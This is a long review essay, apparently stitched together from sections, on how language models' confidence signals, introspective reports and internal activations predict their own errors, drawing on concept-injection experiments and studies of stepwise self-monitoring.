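Cacioli used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the work, then replaced it with the percentage by which the confidence signal reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. For four small open models answering trivia questions, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30%. It was smallest on science and technology for every model, so a single figure for how informative a model's confidence is may hide weak subjects. Cacioli also had to correct the automatic grader, which had failed to recognize 53% of one model's right answers, often because the answer was part of a longer sentence. After the correction, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped from first to third.

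### Four ways to read a language model's confidence

Much of the work on language models starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. They also developed two confidence signals for open questions.

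P(True) is a confidence signal. The model proposes an answer and is then given that answer again with the options "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved the signal on short questions and helped less on long ones.

P(IK), for "I know", is closer to a feeling of knowing, because it comes before any answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, recorded how often it was right, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share from the question alone. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On a test of completing story passages, it reached only 0.61, and its estimates were uniformly low. Adding other tasks, including story completion, to the training raised the story score to 0.85. Human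 feelings of knowing are attractive because they come ready-made for any task, and P(IK) lacks this advantage. It did, sensibly, rise when the prompt contained a text relevant to the question.

Researchers now use four main kinds of signal:

| Signal | How to obtain it | What it takes | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | Almost no computation, but access to the probabilities | As the model writes the answer |
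| Stated number | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | A few extra tokens | Usually after the answer, though one can ask before |
| Agreement across samples | Have the model answer several times and find the share that gave the commonest answer | A full attempt for every sample | After two or more attempts |
| Classifier on activations | Train a small program to predict success from the model's internal state | Access to activations and many graded attempts, then almost nothing per question | Before the answer begins, or at any point during it |

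P(True) is a hybrid, since it prompts the model for a judgment but takes the signal from a token probability. P(IK) belongs with the classifiers, although Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the extra output. Such a predictor may partly learn how hard a question is for anyone, so it is uncertain what it tracks.

The choice of confidence method often depends on how much of the model a user can access. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, of which 11 need only the model's text and 16 need its internal numbers. Users of commercial models normally can't see activations, but these models frequently return token probabilities, as *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) points out.

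Token probabilities also match the human cues most closely. Cacioli describes them as a measure of fluency, which reflects both how naturally the words follow and whether the answer is good. They still discriminated fairly well in Cacioli's tests, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.85.

Agreement between repeated attempts takes more tokens to measure than the other confidence signals. An agent that has thirty problems and half the tokens it needs can't try each problem eight times to decide which ones to try. Agreement can also mislead, because a model's answers agree perfectly when it makes the same mistake every time.

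All four signals estimate whether the model can answer correctly now. None is a judgment of learning, which predicts how well the model will do later, after practice or a delay.

### How the methods compare

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement in three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They also tested a simple average of the two. These are the AUROCs:

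| Signal | Attempts | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated number, averaged | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Using both agreement between attempts and stated confidence works better with two attempts than using either signal alone with eight. This is probably because two attempts can only agree or disagree, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence helps to break the ties. For an agent on a limited budget, it looks worthwhile to make a second attempt on important problems, but usually not to continue to an eighth.

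Some results differed from the averages. Agreement did better than stated confidence on law questions and on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that, for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions, agreement correlated best with being right, but stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to leave blank. The sample was too small to separate the two reliably. On AIME problems every signal was weak. None of the signals was reliable enough to use alone for deciding when to abstain.

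Studies may disagree partly because of how researchers take the measurements. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question, below the 0.70 for stated confidence, but reached 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

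The higher figure is more relevant to a system that monitors itself while it works, since it would read the probabilities as it wrote the answer. But the probabilities read at that point were too high on average in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. They would be useful for ranking answers, but an agent would need to correct them before comparing them with a threshold.

When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The strongest current models may do better. Most of the models Kim and Kang tested were small, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence, though often too high, tends to become better calibrated as models improve.

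When a system must decide something before attempting a task, a classifier on its activations is the natural choice. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained simple classifiers to predict success from a model's activations just before it began to answer. They used the predictions to choose a suitable model from a group for each question. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

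The early signal got weaker as the models reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B used little reasoning, the classifier's AUROC on mathematics was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a predictor that used only the words of the question. With the most reasoning, the figures were 0.64 and 0.58, although the model had become more accurate. A more complex classifier recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76, so some of the information was still there but harder to extract. But more can also go right or wrong during a long attempt, and an estimate made at the start can't account for that. An agent that reasons at length probably needs to update its estimate as it goes, as people do.

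A model's internal state can hold a good deal of information about which answers are wrong, even when almost none of it shows up in the confidence the model reports. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), nearly 98% of the confidence ratings from the small model Gemma 3 4B were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. Classifiers trained on the same model's activations reached up to 0.84.

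## Do language models have access to their own internal states?

The four views differ on how much it matters if a model's activations contain information about its mistakes that its reports leave out. An alarm for broken expectations relies on results that an outsider can also see, such as time spent or a failed check, and a performance profile mostly does too. But someone who relies on a model's stated confidence, or on its account of why it failed, assumes that the model can use information an observer lacks. Asking the model would add nothing if a second program could produce the same report from the same question and answer.

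### What would count as access

Philosophers call this source of knowledge privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain it with hunger. You know that you're hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to work it out from your face or what you say. They say a language model has strict privileged access to a quantity only if the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has only the model's input and output texts can't.

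One apparent example of such access involves sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song and colleagues then varied the kind of sentence. The model usually reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence inferred the temperature at least as accurately. The first model had apparently judged the temperature from the style of its text, as any reader could.

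*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state it describes were different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but probably just repeating its training. The state must also influence the report internally, which rules out a model that works out that it is fixated on bread by rereading its own output. Finally, the model must register something about its state before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates the concept of love and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that any model meets this last criterion.

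In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. The second requires a model to represent something about its own representations, for example that its answer was a guess. They point out that a model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, yet nobody thinks it is introspecting. A report can therefore depend on an internal state without being about that state.

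Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about human introspection. Some connect it closely with consciousness, and others consider it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing how well different models could predict the same model. Instead of answering a question, such as whether a company should charge for software updates, a model predicted some property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it favoured making money. The researchers trained each model on facts about its own answers and a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new sets of questions. GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did.

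The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training. It then predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, although they had not trained it on the new answers to the hypothetical questions. If it had relied on stored facts about its earlier behaviour, it would have predicted the old behaviour better.

Song and colleagues, who tested models' knowledge of language, offer another explanation, which Lindsey summarises. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Suppose that model A predicts its own answers 50% of the time, and a very different model B predicts A's answers 35% of the time. If a close relative of A also predicts A's answers nearly 50% of the time, A's advantage over B comes from similarity rather than self-knowledge. Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves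 beyond what similarity would explain. This explanation also applies to the experiment with changed behaviour, since the changed GPT-4o resembles itself more than it resembles the old version.

Lindsey still counts this as a kind of privileged access to the model's own learned abstractions, but not as awareness of its processing. According to Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model might silently work out its answer and then report a property of that answer. Such a dry run could help with control. But it probably works only for answers the model can produce with little or no written reasoning, whereas an agent most needs a forecast before a problem that will take thousands of tokens.

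Models can also learn lasting facts about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models then reported those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that these reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens.

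Even the knowledge that current models have stored about themselves has large gaps. In quick tests for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) found that leading models know their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Models barely changed their estimates when they were allowed to search the web and run code to test themselves. An agent that must decide which of thirty problems it can solve would do better to consult a record of its past results than to rely on its own estimate.

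### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Researchers usually have no independent way to check a model's answers about its internal state. Lindsey addressed this problem by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection. To represent bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that can later be added to the model's activations.

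Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while the model read the question and responded. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept and wrote coherently. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

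Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best strength and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released versions gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. So the models missed most injections, but a "yes" was informative. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials. Even at that rate, a "yes" from Opus 4 or 4.1 would be right about 87% of the time if half of all trials contained an injection.

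Several checks ruled out simple explanations. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 might also have said yes only because that let it talk about bread, so in one version Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

But the explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, and just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept. An agent at work won't normally be told what to look for.

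In an experiment closer to ordinary self-monitoring, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to respond to an unrelated sentence with a word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. It more often accepted the word as its own if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it read the sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the word had appeared, didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was intended, which could help an agent notice a slip. In the bread example, though, the model also invented a reason for thinking of the word.

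### How much the prompt matters

Lindsey's vector was still present while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed first exchange, then removed it before asking the model about the injection. A model stores internal results for each token it reads and uses them when processing later tokens. The text contained no clue to the concept, so any information about it had to come from these stored results.

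With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document arguing that such introspection is possible and explaining how earlier states could reach later processing. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

Results from two larger models complicate the conclusion that models can introspect once told how. The table shows the average of the rates for correctly saying yes and correctly saying no, where chance is 50%.

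| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document made Llama much worse. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best result, 84%, came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as correctly describing the injection, so the model evidently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

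Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked at intermediate layers to estimate which answer the network was heading towards. The signal for "yes" was strong around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. They could often recover which of nine concepts they had injected, too. With the best prompt for this, they identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but they never identified cats or bread.

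Macar, Yang and colleagues offer one explanation for the weak output in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They report that detection is strongest when a model plays the trained assistant, and that it comes mostly from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, removing an activation pattern associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training may therefore create the ability to report injections but also discourage models from using it.

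Researchers can also train models to detect injected vectors. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that detected only 1.2% of injections before training and learned to detect them reliably, even when the vector was present for a single token. Training can produce a useful detector, but success after training is weak evidence of what models could do before it.

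### What a model could report

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for identifying which internal states a model might be able to report. It estimates how much each activation pattern raises the chance that the model will produce a given word, now or later. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find patterns that could become words in many contexts.

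These patterns make up a small part of the model's activity. When they were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with complex reasoning. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. It also picked up a bug in code the model was reading, and "damn" when the model thought about something it had been told not to think about.

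A meta-level could use information about progress through a task and awareness of a failed attempt, so the model has something to draw on when it reports on itself. But these readings came from a researcher's instrument. They show that the information is in a form the model could put into words, though it might still describe it inaccurately when asked about itself. The lens is also approximate and finds only concepts that match single tokens. Most of the model's activity lies outside these patterns, which makes it less likely that a model can fully explain why its reasoning failed.

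### Labels that an outsider could guess

Some apparent successes don't require internal access. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Ji-An and colleagues in which models learned from examples to report on their own activations. A model saw sentences with labels derived from its activations, then had to label new sentences. Many of the sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her.

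Singh and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. For labels based on the main direction in which activations varied, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. These classifiers did about as well as the models or better. Other labels came from a moral classifier. When the researchers shuffled that classifier's training labels, so that it defined an arbitrary direction in the activations, the models' accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label. The models had probably been relying on the meaning of the sentences.

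Another test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt contains. A model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt presents evidence for Rome. The researchers measured the internal strength of each belief, sorted the values into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on just two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

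| Prediction accuracy | Llama 3 70B, learned belief | Llama 3 70B, prompt's belief | Gemma 3 27B, learned belief | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier with two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifiers may have done better than the models partly because they had several hundred examples to learn from, while the models had 30. But the classifiers were never given the conflicting evidence, so the names alone must contain much of the answer, perhaps because they indicate how well known the places are.

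These results don't prove that the models lack access to their internal states. The models might have used internal information that happened to agree with the public cues. Failing to report an arbitrary direction is also only weak evidence against access, since people can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons either. Still, a test can't establish privileged access if an outsider can pass it.

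Aoki and colleagues designed a test, based on neurofeedback, that an outsider couldn't pass. In human neurofeedback, people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a pattern in their brain activity, and they gradually learn to produce the pattern. Aoki and colleagues told a model to output the same sentence 50 times and maximise a score, without telling it how the score was calculated. The score came from a classifier that measured a feature, such as positive sentiment, in the model's activations. Because the words never changed, the model could improve its score only by changing its internal state.

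The experiment tested Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion, on sentences about sentiment, morality and truth. In the middle layer on the sentiment test, the readings rose over time whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets.

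This is good evidence against reliable control of hidden features, but weaker evidence against monitoring. People can notice that they are anxious without being able to stop. The models also had to work out which feature the score measured, and the feedback was noisy because the classifier was right only 73.1% of the time on average. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about a particular word while copying an unrelated sentence, all of them represented the word more strongly than when told not to think about it. But that prompt named the target, so the result doesn't meet Aoki and colleagues' requirement.

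### Detecting an injection or just something odd

Concept injection avoids the problem of public cues, because nothing in the text reveals the vector. The remaining dispute is about what a model detects when it says yes. General anomaly detection could produce the same report in four steps:

1. The vector moves the activations away from their usual pattern for this text.
2. A later part of the network responds to unusual patterns of any kind and weakens the default answer, "no".
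3. The model answers "yes".
4. The vector also makes words about bread more likely, so the model names bread when it has to name something.

Detection comes before the word "bread", as Lindsey requires. But the model never has to represent that somebody altered its activations. Singh and colleagues make the point with an even simpler rule, which prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size.

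Some evidence supports this account. The mechanism Macar and colleagues found in Gemma resembles the second step, since early features that respond to the injection suppress later ones that produce the default "no". Lederman and Mahowald also argue that models can detect an injection without identifying its content. Lindsey found something similar with random vectors, which represent no particular concept. At a much greater strength, these led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no apparent pattern.

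To separate the explanations, a researcher needs trials in which the model's state is unusual but nobody has touched its activations. Singh and colleagues created them by adding a line to the prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. The model then chose between three answers. The two explanations predict different results:

| Trial | If the model detects injections | If it detects anything unusual |
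|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | "Nothing" | "Nothing" |
| Prompt about an obsession | "Prompt" | "Prompt" or "injection", no better than guessing |
| Injected concept | "Injection" | "Prompt" or "injection", no better than guessing |

With only "injection" and "nothing" to choose from, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. They also labelled the obsession prompts as injections, but neither answer let them attribute the effect to the prompt. With the third answer available, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen3 mostly answered "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two answers and failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got good results from it with longer prompts.

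Lindsey has a partial reply. Claude models could name an injected word and also copy out the sentence they had read during the injection, without confusing the two. But the question specified whether to report the thought or the text, so the models never had to work out where something odd had come from.

Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also concede that training could probably teach a model to tell the two kinds of trial apart, and that a system might monitor its states without knowing what caused them. A model's failure on the test therefore shows only that detecting an injection isn't enough to establish introspection.

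Researchers could also inject a concept into one of five sentences and ask the model which one. This would test for more than a general sense that something is wrong. The test would be harder if another sentence contained strange text, because a model that responded to any oddity would often pick that sentence instead of the one with the injection. Even then, a model might pass by learning what an injection does to its activations, so researchers would also need to study the mechanism. They can inspect a model's computations far more fully than a psychologist can inspect a brain.

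### Replications and newer models

Attempts to repeat Lindsey's experiment have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure on a very large open model and suggests that Anthropic's post-training makes the difference. *Introspection or entropy?* examines whether injection also makes open models say yes to unrelated factual questions, and argues that these models don't show introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift toward "yes" on questions with obvious answers. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts the shift was larger than on the question about injection.

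*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, repeating existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they have learned to describe themselves, which complicates the results. Shiller notes that outsiders can't directly test the most promising models, and thinks researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models really are different. That seems fair, since open models can produce a similar pattern of answers and then fail the test with three choices.

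But most of the evidence comes from older models. Opus 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments, and the sceptical experiments mainly used Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and found that 44% had largely disappeared by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. The findings that disappeared were mostly failures that newer models no longer show. Current models may therefore do better on the three-way test, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it, since Lindsey found no strong link between capability and detection among the Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1.

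### Whether control needs privileged access

Many decisions don't require a system to have privileged access to its own internal states. People judge their own answers partly by how quickly they come to mind and how familiar they feel, and these judgments are often accurate. An agent that has learned that it usually fails on long geometry problems can skip the next one without examining its internal state. This is a good decision even though an observer with the same record would recommend it too.

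Public cues stop helping when they are the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose ten problems look routine, and the agent gets 80% of routine problems right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the agent should answer all ten, for an average score of 8 − 6 = 2. An internal signal that flagged both wrong answers would let it leave them blank and score 8, while flagging only one would let it score 5.

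Cues can also mislead. If the problems look routine but contain a trap that reduces the success rate to 30%, the agent will still answer all ten and score 3 − 21 = −18. An internal signal could prevent this only if the trap detectably affected the agent's processing, and it may not.

A model's internal signals do seem to help predict whether it will succeed. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned briefly about mathematics, the classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on its activations predicted success better than a program that used only the words of the question. A better predictor without access to the activations might close some of that gap. Because the classifier was a separate program, the result shows that a designer can use the model's internal states, whether or not the model can report them.

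The views therefore require different amounts of access. A decision theorist can use a number from any source if it predicts progress or success. The metacognitive loop can raise an alarm from a general sense that something is odd, but choosing a response often requires knowing the source of the trouble. An agent that can't tell a misleading prompt from a fault in its own processing may check its reasoning when it should reread its instructions. The explanatory view requires the most access because it needs an accurate account of causes. A model's written reasoning omits some influences on its answer, and Opus 4.1's invented reason for saying "bread" suggests that asking the model afterwards won't reliably reveal them.

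Training a model to detect concept vectors that researchers inject into its activations may not help it much with monitoring or controlling its own reasoning. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model until it detected injected concepts with 100% accuracy and identified 84% of them. The training transferred only to a limited extent to other tests, including one of whether the model could control its internal concepts. An agent solving thirty problems will need to detect its own mistakes much more often than injected concepts.

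## Can a system detect its own errors, or does it need a separate monitor?

Suppose the agent with thirty problems writes a wrong sign in the fourth line of a proof. Some researchers think the agent itself has the best chance of noticing. Like an outside observer, it has the problem and the written work, but it also has its own activations, which contain information that doesn't appear in the text. Others think that whatever caused the error will also keep the agent from noticing it. If the agent wrote the wrong sign because it misremembers a formula, it will check the proof against the same wrong formula.

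Each side is probably right about some errors. A second attempt will often expose a careless slip, because the slip departs from what the agent usually does. But a false belief produces the same wrong answer every time, and the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

The best evidence on false beliefs comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so they mostly either knew an answer or didn't. Before answering each question, a model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option, which was the measure of accuracy. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

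Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with its accuracy. They then trained each model along with a small extra output that read its activations, and the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the rise may come from taking the estimate from the extra output instead of asking the model to state it, but every model improved on every set of questions.

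Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned to track. One candidate was accuracy, and the other was output consistency, or how concentrated a model's answers are on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. H is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability.

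If a model puts 0.97 on one wrong option out of four and 0.01 on each of the others, H is about 0.168 and log 4 is about 1.386, so consistency is about 0.88, but accuracy is only 0.01. If the favoured option had been right, accuracy would have been 0.97 and consistency would still have been 0.88. A model that bases its confidence on consistency will therefore be equally sure in both cases.

When Qwen3.5-9B was tested on new areas of medicine, its trained confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although it did worse than that on many questions by repeatedly choosing the same wrong option. A model that bases its confidence on the spread of its answers would not predict less than 25%, because that is the chance of being right when answers are spread evenly over four options.

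On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all the tests, confidence tended to follow accuracy on questions similar to the training set and consistency on less similar ones.

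Yax and colleagues describe the first kind of tracking as third-person knowledge, because an observer could learn the same thing from the model's past results. Tracking consistency is closer to first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state, and this is the kind that carries over to new subjects. They suggest that the limit arises because a model learns from text that contains false statements, so it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the two may produce the same internal signal. People may have a similar limit. Yax and colleagues cite Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they see reflects their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

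The experiment shows that this training didn't teach the models to recognise confident errors on distant topics. An internal sign of such errors could still exist, and larger models that reason in writing might find a contradiction that they would miss if they answered quickly.

Consistency can still be useful if the agent also keeps a record of its results in each subject. Suppose 95% of the agent's highly consistent answers are right in algebra but only 60% in medicine. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so the agent should answer the algebra questions and leave the medical ones blank. Yax and colleagues likewise speculate that a mixture of the two kinds of knowledge may come close to the best a system can do. But the agent can't tell from the record which of its medical answers are wrong.

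### Confidence during reasoning

A model has more chances to detect a mistake in a long calculation because it writes down each step before the next. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models do detect their mistakes. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they gave one confidence figure for that step being right and another for everything so far being right. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solution but not the confidence figures, then looked for the first mistaken step. In a trial on 100 solutions with known errors, it picked the exact step 85 times.

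Theron kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left 2,017 solutions with a mistake. At the first mistake, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of Llama's mistakes and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' mistakes. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated sound steps from bad ones with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561.

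The models' confidence estimates also didn't reflect how the risk of error accumulates across steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole solution has about a 74% chance of being right. The models gave nearly the same estimate for the whole solution as for the latest step.

In the second part of the study, Theron cut solutions off just after the first mistake, replaced both confidence figures with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron did the same with sound solutions. The table shows how often the model reached the right final answer.

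| Model | After a mistake, marked 95% | After a mistake, marked 10% | After sound steps, marked 95% | After sound steps, marked 10% | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 44.6% |

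All four models corrected more mistakes after the low figure, even though it didn't indicate what was wrong. The effect was larger for every model except Mistral when the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever its confidence that nothing was wrong fell below 50%. With that instruction, Phi-4 recovered from 38.5% of its mistakes and Qwen from 38.0%. So these models could respond to doubt but hardly ever expressed it at the right moment.

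Doubt also did harm, because the models abandoned some sound work. The last column gives the precision that an outside monitor would need, meaning the share of its alarms that point to real mistakes:

required precision = loss on sound steps / (gain on mistakes + loss on sound steps)

For Llama this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. A monitor's precision depends on both how good the monitor is and how often mistakes occur. Suppose it catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If one step in ten is a mistake, two thirds of its alarms are real, which is enough for three of the four models. If one step in fifty is a mistake, only 27% are real, and inserting doubt at every alarm would make all four models worse. A more reliable reasoner therefore needs a monitor that is better at distinguishing mistakes from sound steps.

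False alarms also accumulate. Theron calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a solution with five sound steps has only a 77% chance of passing without a false alarm.

Theron offers three possible explanations for the flat confidence. Writing a step may commit the model to it, the model may be unable to judge the step, or it may have internal doubt that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The third fits the small Gemma model whose activations contained far more information about its errors than its stated confidence did. To distinguish between the first two, Theron proposes showing a model its own steps in a fresh prompt, without the confidence figures. If the model found the mistake there, the problem would be checking work while still writing it.

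None of the four models had the long-reasoning training that teaches newer models to backtrack, so the results may not apply to newer models. They do show that a program should test such stated figures before using them to decide which lines of reasoning to keep or discard.

### Error signals in the activations

If the doubt exists but doesn't appear in the text, a designer could read the activations instead. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried this with arithmetic problems of two to four stages. They replaced the result of an earlier stage with a wrong one, for example by adding one to it or multiplying it by ten, and let the model continue. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the activations if the context contained an error.

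The classifier detected the models' errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher for all five model versions and above 0.91 on kinds of error not in its training data. The models' text didn't reveal the errors. The four versions that answered without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 attempts each. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only the highest or lowest score, with similar error rates at both.

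But the classifier couldn't predict which corrupted problems the model would fail. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when the model solved a problem without the corruption but not with it. On this test, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. Both results can hold if every corrupted context gets a score near the maximum. The scores then separate corrupted contexts from clean ones but can't rank the corrupted ones by how likely the model is to recover.

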